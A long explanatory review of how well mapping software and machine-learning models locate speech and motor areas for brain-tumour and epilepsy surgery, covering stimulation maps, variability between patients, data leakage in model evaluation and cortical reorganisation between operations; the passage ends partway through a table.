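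According to Chang and colleagues, the 2014 map gave an 83% probability of speech arrest in the left ventral premotor cortex. That is far above 30.3%, probably in large part because the 83% describes a whole region and the 30.3% a single square centimetre. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs the figure for the smaller area, because a region can nearly always contain a speech site even if any given spot in it usually does not.

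### What a yes or no hides at a 30% location

Suppose every patient has one speech patch of 1.5 square centimetres, which can lie anywhere within the same 5-square-centimetre stretch of frontal cortex. If the patch is equally likely to cover any spot in the stretch, each spot has a 1.5/5, or 30%, chance of being a speech site. A tool that uses only these group-wide probabilities, and labels a spot as a speech site when the chance is above 50%, will label the whole stretch negative in every patient. It will be right for 70% of the tissue but will miss the speech patch every time. A surgeon who trusted it and removed the whole stretch would remove every patient's speech patch.

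If the cutoff is instead 25%, the tool will label the whole stretch positive. It will never miss the patch, but a surgeon who follows it will leave 3.5 square centimetres of removable cortex in each patient. Changing the cutoff switches the label for the whole stretch from safe to dangerous without adding any information about where the patch is.

The best cutoff depends on how bad each error is. Say that removing a functional site is k times as harmful as sparing a harmless one. If the chance that a site is functional is p, then cutting has an expected harm of k × p and sparing has an expected harm of 1 − p. Sparing is better when

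p > 1 / (1 + k).

With k = 9, the cutoff is 10%, so a spot with a 30% chance of being functional should be treated as functional until someone tests it. A 50% cutoff corresponds to k = 1, which means counting the loss of a speech site as no worse than leaving removable tissue behind. A tool that displays only "yes" or "no" has a cutoff built in, so the surgeon can't choose it. If that cutoff is 50%, the tool displays the same "no" for a 30% chance as for a 1% chance, although a surgeon would want to stimulate the 30% spot before cutting.

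Real speech sites are spread unevenly across the cortex. A tool that measures the patient's own connections or activity may move the group map's 30% probability closer to 0 or 100%, which adding more patients to the map cannot do.

### Why matching the folds does not match the functions

Software has to align one brain with another to build a group map or apply an atlas. Some methods match the whole volume of the brain, and others match the grooves and folds of its surface. Folding patterns differ between people, for example in how deep a groove is or whether it is continuous. Good alignment removes much of this difference, but it doesn't remove differences in where a function sits relative to the folds.

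Suppose two patients have brains with identical folds, but one has a speech site at the back of the lower frontal lobe and the other has it 2 cm higher. Even the best possible alignment would leave the speech sites 2 cm apart, because the folds already match. A sharper scan or a better algorithm would not help, since the folds don't differ between the two patients. A fold is typically about 1 cm wide, so a label copied from one patient to the other could end up on the wrong fold.

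How well the brain's folds predict the location of a function depends on the area. *A Probabilistic Functional Atlas of Human Occipito-Temporal Visual Cortex* measured, for each point on an aligned brain, the share of people in whom a given functional area included that point. A part of the early visual cortex, which receives signals from the eyes first, overlapped well between people. An area that responds to faces overlapped less, even though the brains and the alignment method were the same.

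Some language areas aren't marked by an obvious fold. Researchers identify area 55b, a small part of the frontal lobe, by how much myelin (the fatty insulation around nerve fibres) it contains and by its activity when people listen or speak silently. In *Functional maps of direct electrical stimulation-induced speech arrest and anomia*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues note that removing area 55b has caused apraxia of speech, a difficulty in planning and coordinating speech sounds. They found a cluster of speech-arrest sites in about the same place. A program that uses only the folds has to place 55b where it lies in the average person.

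The amount of cortex involved also differs. Patients in the 2016 series had up to four speech-arrest sites and up to eight anomia sites, although these counts partly depend on how much brain the surgeon exposed. Language sites are also patchy, with at least one negative site between the positive ones in most of the patients described by Sanai and colleagues. Labelling tissue by atlas area treats everything inside the area's border as interchangeable, an assumption that Alexandratou and colleagues call "manifestly violated".

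Mezjan, Rech and colleagues (2026), in *Picture naming*, found a similar spread in 66 epilepsy patients with electrodes implanted inside the brain. Stimulation disrupted naming at 376 of 1,937 sites. These positive sites extended over 69 mm along the underside of the temporal lobe, with the highest rates towards the back. Overlap with the inferior longitudinal fasciculus, a tract that runs along the temporal lobe, separated positive from negative sites with an AUC of only 0.67. The best tract reached 0.73. The tracts came from atlases rather than the patients' own scans, so these figures show how little average anatomy can predict, and a patient's own tracts might predict the sites better.

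Some of the scatter in all these maps comes from how researchers record the sites. The oldest series in Lu and colleagues' study, from Montreal in the 1940s and 1950s, recorded sites on hand-drawn brains. Chang and colleagues estimate that marking a site and matching it to the scan adds an error of 2 to 3 mm, which is too small to move a speech site from the frontal lobe to the temporal lobe.

Disease may account for more of the variation. In the 2016 series, patients with unusually placed sites were more likely to have a tumour in Broca's or Wernicke's area (odds ratio 7.2, confidence interval 1.7 to 31). The estimate is rough, but it fits with some functions having moved after the tumour appeared. Surgeons do not open healthy people's skulls to map language, so no stimulation series shows how much people would differ without a tumour or epilepsy.

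### Which hemisphere carries language

A tool can also look for language on the wrong side of the brain. Doctors traditionally find the language-dominant hemisphere with the Wada test, in which they inject a sedative into the artery that supplies one hemisphere and check whether the patient can still speak. *Homotopic organization of essential language sites* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2011) cites an early Wada series of epilepsy patients in which language was in the right hemisphere in 4% of right-handers and 15% of non-right-handers. Another 15% of the non-right-handers used both hemispheres. Later imaging studies of healthy people found right-sided dominance in up to 7.5% of right-handers and up to 22% of left-handers.

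Between 1999 and 2010, surgeons at UCSF mapped language in 334 awake patients. They mapped the right hemisphere in 15 of them, because a Wada test had shown that it carried some or all of the patient's language. Fourteen of the 15 were left-handed or ambidextrous. The right-handed patient had already had surgery on his right frontal lobe at another hospital, under general anaesthesia, and had language problems for six to eight months afterwards. He had the Wada test only after that. A tool that inferred from his right-handedness that his left hemisphere was dominant for language would not have warned the first surgeon.

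The layout in these 15 patients mirrored the usual one on the left. All 14 speech-arrest sites lay at the lower end of the motor fold or next to it, in the back part of the right-sided counterpart of Broca's area. Nine of the 12 anomia sites lay towards the back of the temporal lobe. A mirrored atlas might therefore work about as well on the right as the ordinary one does on the left, once the surgical team knows which side handles language.

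Classifying people as "left" or "right" dominant is too simple for those who use both hemispheres for language. Two patients whose Wada results favoured the left still had speech-arrest sites on the right. The balance between hemispheres may also differ between tasks. In the data pooled by Alexandratou and colleagues, the right hemisphere contained 15% of speech-arrest sites but only 3% of naming sites. These shares do not measure how common right-sided sites are, because surgeons map language mostly on the left, but they suggest that a naming test alone could miss some of the right hemisphere's role in speech.

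### A second language, spoken or signed

A bilingual person may have separate sites for each language. Surgeons find such sites only if they test both languages, and often they do not. In the 2008 UCSF series, 18 of the 250 patients spoke English as a second language, but the surgeons mapped everyone in English. A site that tested negative in one of these 18 patients might still have been essential for the patient's first language.

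Sukunda, Faust and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the neural substrates of verbal and sign language*, tested two languages in one operation on a 55-year-old hearing man with a glioblastoma in the left temporal and parietal lobes. He grew up speaking German, learned German Sign Language as an adult, and had used it daily at home for 15 years. The surgeons stimulated the exposed cortex while he named objects, and again while he looked at pictures of signs and said what they meant.

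The surgeons found seven positive sites. Stimulation disrupted only object naming at three of them, only sign recognition at another three, and both at the seventh. At one of the sign-only sites, the patient took the sign for "thank you" to mean "apple". Both signs start near the mouth and move outward, but they differ in hand shape. The current had apparently disturbed his ability to tell hand shapes apart while leaving him able to name objects. If the surgeons had tested only object naming, as many teams do, they would have classed all three sign-only sites as safe.

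This is one patient, and the count may overstate how separate the sites are. With only three tests per site, a site could be positive for one task and negative for the other by chance. The surgeons also had few pictures of signs and had to repeat them. Earlier cases conflict. In one report, the sites for speech and signing were the same, and in another they did not overlap, but the surgeons had mapped different areas with different tasks. Sukunda and colleagues add that the late start may matter as much as the signing, because some studies have found that languages learned later occupy more separate areas of cortex.

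The result makes "language area" an incomplete label for software. A model trained on picture naming in one language learns where that task fails. A site it labels negative may still be needed for a second language, and nobody can correct this later unless the training data include tests in that language.

### What people have in common

The areas that control movement vary much less in position between people than those for language. In the 15 patients with right-sided mapping, all 29 sites where stimulation moved the face lay in the motor fold, and all 21 sites where it caused a sensation in the face lay in the fold behind. The central sulcus, the groove between these folds, is one of the easiest to recognise, so it is a reliable landmark for labelling the primary motor cortex. Alexandratou and colleagues' map shows some movement sites behind the groove, but they suggest that current may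 have spread across it through short fibres. If so, the map exaggerates how much the motor area varies.

Language also has a shared layout, on a coarser scale. Lu and colleagues compared 598 patients from Montreal, San Francisco, Montpellier and Shanghai, most of whom spoke English, French or Mandarin. For each hospital, they calculated the share of language sites in each brain region. For speech arrest, the correlation between hospitals ranged from 0.60 to 0.85, and about 65% of all 917 sites belonged to one cluster centred on the lower motor fold. Correlations for anomia were weaker, from 0.37 to 0.80. The hospitals had used different equipment and current settings over seven decades, so a common method is unlikely to explain the agreement. A surgeon can reasonably use such a map to choose which spots to test first.

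Coletta, Avesani and colleagues present the largest collection in *Integrating direct electrical brain stimulation with the human connectome*. It contains 4,137 positive DES points from 612 glioma patients, 2,906 on the cortex and 1,231 deeper in the brain, and covers 12 functions. The researchers used each cortical point as a seed in resting-state scans of 1,000 healthy people. For each function, they combined the results into two networks, one positively and one negatively correlated with its sites. When they left out one point at a time and rebuilt the networks from the rest, the missing point fell in the positively correlated network 97.8% of the time.

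This is good evidence that sites for the same function belong to a common network, but weak evidence that the map can locate a site in a new patient. Choosing between two brain-wide networks is much easier than choosing between neighbouring square centimetres. The researchers also left out single points rather than whole patients, so other points from the same person could help to predict the missing one. The collection contains no negative sites, so it cannot be used to calculate the chance that stimulation at a particular spot will be positive. When Coletta and colleagues added 241 negative sites from another team's patients, most fell at the edges of the positively correlated networks, but some fell in prominent parts of them.

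The pooled maps also share patients, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. The 256 patients in the largest group of Alexandratou and colleagues' analysis are also among the 612. Lu and colleagues' San Francisco patients are the same ones used for the 2016 probability maps.

Coletta and colleagues acknowledge that their group map cannot show how an individual differs from it, and they built a separate check that uses resting-state scans to flag unusual language networks. It flagged a small share of both patients and healthy people. But in the 34 patients who had both scans and stimulation, it classed none of the 95 DES points as unusual, so the researchers could not show whether it would detect a patient whose language sites lie outside the usual areas.

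## What happens when a model labels a patient unlike those it learned from

A labelling tool has to work on patients whose functional areas lie in places its training data did not contain. Researchers can check this with a held-out patient test, in which they train a model without any data from one patient and use it to label that patient's brain. In an easier test, they hold back only some of each patient's data. One study of electrical recordings ran both tests on the same model, and the gap between the scores roughly indicates how much accuracy the model loses on a new patient.

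### Predicting speech arrest from recordings

In *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Speech Arrest During Direct Cortical Stimulation Mapping* (2025), Emami, Khalilian-Gourtani and colleagues trained a model to predict where DES would stop speech. They worked with 16 epilepsy patients at a New York hospital who had grids of electrodes, spaced 1 cm apart, on their brains to monitor their seizures. Each patient completed 400 trials across five tasks: repeating spoken words, reading words aloud, naming pictures, naming a word from its spoken definition, and completing sentences.

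Clinicians separately applied DES through pairs of electrodes. If the current stopped the patient's speech but not their movement, both electrodes counted as critical. Electrodes counted as non-critical if testing them did not stop speech, and the researchers left out untested ones. About 17% of the electrodes were critical. A site where stimulation only made the patient misname a picture would count as non-critical, so the model does not learn to flag such sites.

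For each trial, the researchers took 750 milliseconds of high-gamma activity around the moment the patient began to speak. They described each electrode with four kinds of features. The first two were the average strength of its signal and how closely the signal's rise and fall matched five typical patterns in the training data. The third was the electrode's anatomical region, one of 26 in a standard atlas. The fourth was its connectivity, meaning how its signal related to those of the patient's other electrodes.

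To measure connectivity, they calculated w(i, j), the size of the correlation between the signals at electrodes i and j, ignoring its sign. An electrode's "strength" is its average correlation with the other electrodes:

S(i) = Σ w(i, j) / (L − 1), summed over every other electrode j,

where L is the number of electrodes in that patient. A second measure, eigenvector centrality, gives more weight to correlations with electrodes that are themselves well connected:

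E(i) = (1/λ) Σ w(i, j) · E(j),

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of correlations. A third measures how strongly an electrode's partners correlate with one another.

The classifier has two stages. In the basic version, the first stage is a linear support vector machine, which multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds the results. For each trial, this gives a probability that the electrode is critical. The second stage averages these probabilities over all trials.

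### One model, two tests

In the easier test, Emami and colleagues randomly divided the electrodes into eight groups, regardless of which patient they came from. They trained the model on seven groups, tested it on the eighth, and repeated this for every group. In the held-out patient test, they trained it on 15 patients, tested it on the sixteenth, and repeated this for every patient. The second test is closer to what a surgeon needs, because a new patient arrives without stimulation results.

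| Information given to the model | AUC, patients mixed | AUC, held-out patients | Precision-recall area, patients mixed | Precision-recall area, held-out patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Region and connectivity | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Region only | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Connectivity only | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Best model (region and connectivity) | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

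With all features, the basic model's AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.77 on held-out patients. The area under the precision-recall curve fell further, from 0.55 to 0.41. Precision is the share of flagged electrodes that are critical, and this area summarises it across all cutoffs. Guessing would score about 0.17, the share of electrodes that are critical, so the model lost more than a third of its advantage over guessing on this measure.

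At the cutoff the researchers used, the basic model flagged 62% of the critical electrodes in held-out patients (its recall, or sensitivity). Only 47% of the electrodes it flagged were critical. At these rates, in a patient with 100 tested electrodes, 17 of them critical, the model would find 10 or 11 of the critical ones, miss 6 or 7, and wrongly flag about 12 others.

The best model replaces the average over trials with a small neural network. For each electrode, the network receives the electrode's region and a histogram of the trial probabilities, which distinguishes a steady 0.5 from a mix of very high and very low values. The first stage uses a support vector machine that can separate the classes with a curved boundary. On held-out patients, this model reached an AUC of 0.87 and a precision-recall area of 0.57. This is a clear improvement, but the model would still miss four or five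 of the 17 critical electrodes, where stimulation stopped speech, and raise about 13 false alarms.

### Why a familiar patient raises the score

When some of a patient's electrodes are in the training data, that data includes information about the patient that nobody would have before stimulation. Suppose a patient's speech area lies unusually high in the frontal lobe. If the training set includes electrodes over that area labeled "critical", the model can apply the same label to test electrodes with similar signals. This is a form of data leakage, in which information about the test cases gets into training and inflates the score.

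Labelling electrodes in pairs probably adds to the leakage, because both electrodes in a stimulated pair get the same label and are usually neighbours with similar signals. When the electrodes are split at random into eight groups, a test electrode's partner is in the training set about seven times out of eight. A shortage of training data cannot explain the lower score on held-out patients, because the model trained on 15/16 of the patients for that test and on only 7/8 of the electrodes for the easier one.

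The mixed test would be more relevant if a surgeon stimulated part of the grid, retrained the model on the results and used it to label the rest. Even then, the researchers would have to keep both electrodes of each pair on the same side of the train-test split.

Leakage can inflate measured accuracy much more when everything recorded from one person has the same label. *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning* (Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of testing neural networks on EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp. In one task, the networks had to distinguish people with Parkinson's disease from healthy people using four-second windows of EEG. When windows from the same person could be in both the training and test sets, three of the four networks came close to 100% accuracy. On people who were not in the training set,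 the networks' median accuracy ranged from 53.3% to 85.4%, and guessing would give 50%. The networks had probably learned to recognise individuals, which is enough to get the diagnosis right if the same person is in the training set.

The scores fell much less when the task was to tell which fist a person was moving or imagining moving. Every person contributed examples of each movement, so recognising the person did not reveal the answer. The speech data are more like the fist data, because one patient can have both critical and non-critical electrodes. That may be why the speech model lost some, but not most, of its accuracy on new patients.

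Data leakage between training and test sets is common in EEG research. *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* (Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 63 studies and found that only 27% had clearly kept each person's data entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, according to Del Pup and colleagues.

### Spotting leakage in a paper

A near-perfect score from a few dozen patients is a good reason to check whether the model was tested on patients it had trained on. The quickest way is to look in the methods section for what the researchers divided at random. If they divided electrodes, trials or time windows, data from one patient probably ended up in both the training and test sets. If they divided patients, the paper will usually mention "leave-one-subject-out" or "grouped" cross-validation.

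Splitting by patient does not help if the researchers have already used the test patients' labels to choose the features. Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, showed how much this can inflate a model's score, using blood samples from 59 people, 40 of whom had Parkinson's disease. They had 22,277 gene measurements per person and kept those that differed most between patients and healthy people. The AUC was 0.998 when they chose the measurements using all 59 people, but 0.711 when they used only the people in each training set.

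Researchers can also leak information when they choose a model based on its score on the test patients. In the Parkinson's task in Del Pup and colleagues' study, one of the larger networks had a median accuracy of 100% on held-out people, but the researchers had used those same people to decide when to stop training. When they used separate people for stopping and testing, the smallest network did best. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) therefore recommends making such choices on a separate set of data, or in an inner round of cross-validation that excludes the test people.

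This affects how much to trust the best speech model's results. Emami and colleagues compared several feature sets, ways of combining trials and six classifiers, then reported the best model's score of 0.87 on the same 16 patients. The model would probably score somewhat lower on a new patient. Most of the improvement came from the new way of combining trials, which raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.84, so the improvement is unlikely to be due only to a lucky choice of classifier.

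### From healthy brains to tumour patients

The held-out patients in this study were similar to the training patients in that they all had epilepsy and the same hospital recorded them with the same kind of grid during the same tasks. The difference is larger when a model trained on healthy volunteers is applied to tumour patients. This could affect even the speech model, because its most informative single input is the electrode's anatomical region, and in a tumour patient that label may come from software trained on undamaged brains.

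One such program, SLANT, is a neural network that divides a structural MRI scan into 133 anatomical regions. In *Presurgical structural connectivity predicts postsurgical cognitive impairment in glioma patients*, Smolders, De Baene and colleagues (2025) used it on 63 patients because FreeSurfer, an older, widely used program, usually fails on brains with large lesions. They note that SLANT's training data included no tumour patients, but describe its accuracy in practice as "surprisingly high".

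They support this by citing Meesters, Landers and colleagues (2023), *Subject-Specific Automatic Reconstruction of White Matter Tracts*. In that study, clinicians judged that SLANT performed very well in about 50 glioma patients, but the researchers published no measurements from those patients. The researchers had also spent about two years using tumour patients to adjust the rest of their software, which traces nerve tracts between SLANT's regions. The clinicians were therefore not judging a finished system on new patients. The published measurements come from 136 healthy volunteers, and Meesters and colleagues say that the system still needs formal testing in patients. Two of the four researchers also worked on the later study, so its praise is not independent.

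SLANT's good record is still plausible because a fold that a tumour has pushed aside often remains recognisable, and SLANT only has to label it, not determine whether the patient needs it for speech.

Parcellation software also makes mistakes in healthy brains. Deutscher, Dennis and colleagues (2025) developed *ENIGMA's advanced guide for parcellation error identification (EAGLE-I)* for patients with traumatic brain injury. It teaches people to find errors in maps from FreeSurfer and FastSurfer, a newer program based on a neural network. Nine trained raters used it to check 62 regions in each of 39 FastSurfer maps. They marked an error in about 13% of these checks, and nearly all the errors were minor. The motor fold and the sensory fold behind it were among the regions with errors in more than a quarter of checks.

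Overall quality ratings did not differ significantly between healthy scans and scans with simulated injuries. However, the researchers had removed the injured area from the maps before raters checked them. They also warn that the raters may have missed shifted borders between neighbouring regions, because noticing these takes detailed knowledge of anatomy. A shifted border could be the most dangerous kind of error for a surgeon using the map to find the motor fold.

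Pollak, Kügler and colleagues (2025), in *FastSurfer-LIT*, tested the effect of a tumour by adding simulated glioblastomas, and the deformation they cause, to 100 healthy scans. On average, 95% of a region's border lay within 2.16 mm of its correct position. This distance fell to 1.34 mm when new software replaced the tumour with artificial healthy-looking tissue before labelling. These averages include regions far from the tumour, so errors next to it are probably larger.

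Filling in a lesion can make a model's labels less accurate. In *FastSurfer parcellation accuracy after lesion filling in moderate-to-severe traumatic brain injury* (Deutscher, Dennis and colleagues, 2025), FastSurfer's regions overlapped the correct ones by 0.93 with simulated injuries left in place, where 1 is perfect. After the program Virtual Brain Grafting filled in the injuries, the overlap fell to 0.81. Many of the injuries were small, which may explain why FastSurfer was accurate without filling. Virtual Brain Grafting also made FastSurfer less accurate on the simulated glioblastomas, so the drop may be due to that program rather than to filling in general.

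Both studies had to simulate lesions. Pollak and colleagues explain that no public collection of scans with lesions also has hand-drawn maps of the whole brain. Without such maps, nobody can measure how often these programs misplace a region in real tumour patients.

### Reading the patient's own activity

Defenders of these tools can reply that an unusual layout is mainly a problem for software that relies on average anatomy. A model that uses recordings of the patient's own brain activity could find a speech area in an unexpected place, if speech areas produce similar signals wherever they are.

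The speech study partly supports this. In held-out patients, a model that used only the anatomical region would wrongly flag about 22 of every 100 electrodes. Adding the patient's own connectivity reduced this to about 12 and found slightly more of the critical sites. The patient's own signals therefore add information beyond average anatomy.

But connectivity by itself was weak, with a precision-recall area of 0.23 on held-out patients, compared with 0.17 for guessing. Much of the best model's improvement also came from using the anatomical region a second time, when combining the trials, which raised the AUC from 0.78 to 0.84. Emami and colleagues explain that this lets the model label sites more or less readily depending on how often a region is involved in language. That helps with typical patients but works against a patient whose speech site is in an unusual region. In the San Francisco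 stimulation series, 8 of 52 patients with speech-arrest sites had one far from the usual location. At that rate, a group of 16 would include two or three such patients, too few to show how well the model handles them.

Nandakumar and colleagues trained their resting-state fMRI model on 51 tumour patients with language in the left hemisphere, then applied it to five patients with language in both. The model found language regions on both sides in all five. It had no examples of this layout in training, so it must have used the patients' own connections to some extent.

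The model correctly labelled 72% of the language regions in the five patients with language on both sides, compared with 85% in the main test. It found language on both sides in all five, but with so few patients, its true success rate could be as low as about 50%. The researchers report no false-alarm rate for these patients, and a model that tended to flag right-sided regions in everyone would have produced the same result. None of the 56 patients had language only on the right, and the labels were again checked against task fMRI, not DES.

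In *Individual-specific resting-state networks predict language dominance in drug-resistant epilepsy*, Lim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) mapped each patient's own networks. Their software assigns each of about 82,000 points on the cortex to one of 15 networks, using about ten minutes of resting-state fMRI. Such a short scan is noisy, so the software combines it with what it has learned about how networks vary between people. An "individual-specific" map therefore still depends partly on the people in the training data.

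To predict language dominance, the researchers counted the points that the software assigned to two language-related networks in the left hemisphere (LH) and the right (RH), then calculated a laterality index:

LI = (LH − RH) / (LH + RH).

A value of 1 means these networks lie entirely on the left, and −1 entirely on the right. In 43 epilepsy patients, the index separated left-dominant patients from the others with an AUC of 0.82, right-dominant patients with an AUC of 0.83, and those who used both hemispheres with an AUC of 0.72.

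When the researchers used versions of the software trained on healthy people, the index no longer differed significantly between the dominance groups, even though the patients were the same and the software still used each patient's own brain activity. Differences between scanners may have contributed, but they are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the version trained on epilepsy patients also produced more consistent networks in a separate group of epilepsy patients from Iowa.

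The index is also hard to interpret for a single patient. It averaged 0.165 in left-dominant patients, 0.056 in those who used both hemispheres, and 0.023 in right-dominant patients. Because the average was positive, indicating left dominance, even in the right-dominant group, a surgeon who relied on the sign alone would often misidentify the dominant side. A useful cutoff would have to come from similar patients, and Lim and colleagues do not state in the main text how many of the 43 patients were right-dominant or used both hemispheres.

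By Lim and colleagues' own counts, the network software had been trained partly on data from at least 20 of the 43 patients. This is a milder form of leakage, because that training did not use the patients' language dominance. In the Parkinson's blood samples, Datta and Miranda Soberanis found that choosing features from the whole group without using the diagnoses did not inflate the score. Still, a cleaner test would use only patients whose data had not trained the software. Lim and colleagues used task fMRI as the reference for dominance, and they recommend checking the index against the Wada test or DES. A correct result would identify the hemisphere that carries language, but not the specific areas within it that the surgeon should spare.

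## How functional maps change as a tumour grows and after it is removed

A label that was correct when a surgeon first mapped a patient can be wrong a few years later. Gliomas usually grow back, and some patients have a second awake operation. When surgeons stimulate the same places again, some sites where stimulation used to stop speech no longer have that effect, and some that did not respond before now do. Researchers call this reorganisation, and most attribute it to plasticity, the brain's ability to change how its cells connect and work together. Some of the differences may instead come from the tests.

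### Within half an hour

The fastest proposed mechanism is unmasking, in which existing but silent connections start to work once something stops suppressing them. Nothing has to grow, so it could take only minutes. Duffau (2001), in *Acute functional reorganisation of the human motor cortex*, reported a possible example in three women with lesions near the motor cortex. Two had low-grade gliomas and one had an arteriovenous malformation, a tangle of abnormal blood vessels. None was weak before surgery.

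Duffau stimulated the motor fold before removing each lesion and again afterwards, with the same current. All seven original motor sites still responded. Six new sites responded too, although stimulation there had produced nothing about 30 minutes earlier. Stimulating each new site moved the fingers, wrist or forearm in the same way as stimulating an original site about 1 cm away. Duffau suggested that pressure from the lesion might have silenced these sites and that removing the lesion let them work again.

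Surgery might instead have made the cortex more excitable, so that the current affected more distant areas. The two patients under general anaesthesia needed 18 mA, more than four times the UCSF maximum for language mapping, and Duffau did not record from the cortex to check for after-discharges. But none of the patients had a seizure, and the 1 cm gap was twice the 5 mm accuracy that Duffau cites for the probe. The third patient, who was awake and needed only 4 mA, also gained two new sites, which an excessive current cannot easily explain.

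In the same period, Duffau operated on six patients with metastases, fast-growing tumours that had spread from cancers elsewhere in the body. Stimulating their motor cortex produced no movement before he removed the tumour, but did afterwards. Unlike the three women, these patients had been weak before surgery, and they recovered immediately. Duffau proposed that a slow lesion gives other motor sites time to take over, while a fast one silences a site before others can replace it.

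The new sites in the three women may have been spare sites that the patients could do without, or they may have been the original motor sites, whose function other sites had taken over. A surgeon could remove a spare site, but Duffau could not tell which they were. In either case, a map made at the start of the operation was out of date by the end.

### Over months and years

Slower changes involve the connections themselves. *Molecular Foundations of Neuroplasticity in Brain Tumours* (Vinueza, Pineda and Leon-Rojas, 2025) describes rodents with implanted gliomas in which the tissue around the tumour contained more of the proteins associated with growing nerve branches and with synapses, the contacts between neurons. But in other rodents, synapses in the hemisphere opposite the tumour were less able to stay strengthened after stimulation. There is little direct evidence from human gliomas,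 so the cellular explanation of what surgeons see is still based mostly on animal studies.

*Functional Mapping before and after Low-Grade Glioma Surgery* (Duffau, 2020) reviews three ways the brain might preserve a function at the whole-brain scale. Cortex around the tumour can take on more of the work. If that is not enough, more distant areas of the same network can contribute. For movement, these include the supplementary motor area, the premotor cortex in front of the motor fold, and parts of the parietal lobe. The matching area in the other hemisphere can also help. The two hemispheres normally inhibit each other through the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres between them, and damage to one may reduce its inhibition of the other.

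Some patients with gliomas in the insula, a fold hidden beneath the frontal and temporal lobes, have extra grey matter in the opposite insula. This is consistent with the other hemisphere helping to compensate, but it does not show that the extra tissue performs the lost functions.

These routes may not occur in a fixed order that starts beside the tumour and ends in the other hemisphere. Some evidence comes from stroke, which has a known starting date. Cirillo, Caulo and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Functional Imaging Techniques to Assess Motor and Language Cortical Plasticity*, explain that activity rises in both hemispheres soon after the first days of a stroke, then returns towards the normal balance in patients who recover movement well. The other hemisphere can therefore become involved early and less involved later. A glioma may have been growing for years before the first scan,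 which makes it hard to tell what changed first.

### The same patients, stimulated twice

A second awake operation gives the most direct evidence of change, because the surgeon can compare two maps of the same brain. Southwell, Hervey-Jumper and colleagues searched the records of 561 glioma patients and found 18 in whom surgeons had tested some of the same places during two operations (*Intraoperative mapping during repeat awake craniotomy reveals the functional plasticity of adult cortex*, 2016). The operations were 4.1 years apart on average. The surgeons had tested 117 sites both times, 101 of them for language.

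Nine of the 22 sites that were positive at the first operation had become negative by the second, while only one of the 95 initially negative sites had become positive. Six of the 18 patients had lost at least one motor or language site, but these losses were not accompanied by any new deficit. Southwell and colleagues conclude that other circuits had maintained the function. With only 22 positive sites, the true rate of loss could plausibly be between about 23% and 61%, and the range is probably wider because several sites came from the same patient.

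In *Iterative Surgical Resections of Diffuse Glioma With Awake Mapping*, Picart and colleagues compared two awake operations in each of 42 patients. They classed the 23 patients with at least two changed sites as high-plasticity and the other 19 as low-plasticity. At the second operation, 23% of the original language sites were still positive in the high-plasticity group, compared with 83% in the low-plasticity group. Some of this difference is to be expected, because the researchers had grouped the patients by how much their sites changed.

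The table pools the two groups, which removes this problem. It uses the site counts that Cirillo and colleagues report, with the numbers of sites kept, lost and gained calculated from their percentages and totals.

| Sites | Southwell and colleagues, all functions | Picart and colleagues, language | Picart and colleagues, movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive at first operation | 22 | 118 | 55 |
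| Still positive at second | 13 (59%) | 49 (42%) | 47 (85%) |
| Became negative | 9 | 69 | 8 |
| Became positive | 1 | 47 | 24 |

The two series found fairly similar rates of loss. For language and movement combined, 55% of the original sites in Picart and colleagues' patients stayed positive, close to the 59% at UCSF. The number of new sites differed sharply, with 71 in one series and one in the other. Part of the reason may be how much cortex the surgeons could compare. Picart and colleagues started with about four positive sites per patient, and Southwell and colleagues with just over one. If a function moves 2 cm and the surgeon retests only the old spot, the surgeon will record a loss and miss the gain.

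*Intraoperative functional remapping unveils evolving patterns of cortical plasticity* (Ng, Valdes and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest series, with 2,082 sites from 101 low-grade glioma patients who each had two operations, usually several years apart. The researchers placed every site on a standard brain and estimated how likely the mapping was to change at each point. The probability was highest in the supplementary motor area, at 63%, and in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe, at 61%. It was 43% in the front part of the ventral premotor cortex and 36% in the middle of the upper temporal fold.

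These are peak values, so they overstate how changeable each area is as a whole. Ng and colleagues looked for the same changes in individual patients and confirmed them in the prefrontal cortex on both sides, the left ventral premotor cortex and the front of the left upper temporal fold. They did not confirm them in the supplementary motor area, although it had the highest peak.

*Perspectives in human brain plasticity sparked by glioma invasion* (Ng, Duffau and Herbet, 2024) reports that speech sites in the ventral premotor cortex tended to move upwards and backwards along the motor fold. This is awkward for labelling tools because, in pooled stimulation maps, current stops speech most often in this region, so a tool trained on those maps will label it with the most confidence. Language sites in the upper temporal fold also tended to move backwards. Some of the changes were in cortex that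 the tumour had not reached, so even tissue away from the tumour may not have kept its old function.

Sometimes these changes let surgeons remove tissue that they had to leave before. *Beyond Broca's and Wernicke's* describes a patient with a glioma in the left temporal lobe. Surgeons limited the first resection because stimulation disrupted language. About three and a half years later, they found no language sites in the same region and removed Wernicke's area completely. Functional MRI afterwards showed language activity in both hemispheres.

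### A definition that inflates the count

In *Direct Evidence of Plasticity within Human Primary Motor and Somatosensory Cortices*, Gibb, Kong and Tate (2020) asked whether such changes also happen in glioblastoma and in the areas where surgeons least expect them. They studied six patients who had two awake operations about seven months apart. They laid a grid of 1 cm squares over photographs of the exposed motor fold and the sensory fold behind it, then compared the squares. They classed 32 of 51 sites (63%) as plastic.

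Most readers would take this to mean that 32 sites had changed. But Gibb and colleagues also counted a site as plastic if it was silent at both operations and the patient had no matching deficit. If stimulating the usual hand area twice produced no movement and the patient could still move the hand, they assumed that hand control had already moved elsewhere before the first operation. Their 51 sites break down as follows:

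| What happened at the site | Sites | Counted as plastic |
|---|---|---|
| Became positive | 9 | Yes |
| Changed to a different function | 4 | Yes |
| Negative at one or both operations, without a deficit | 19 | Yes |
| Lost function, with a deficit | 14 | No |
| Kept the same function | 5 | No |

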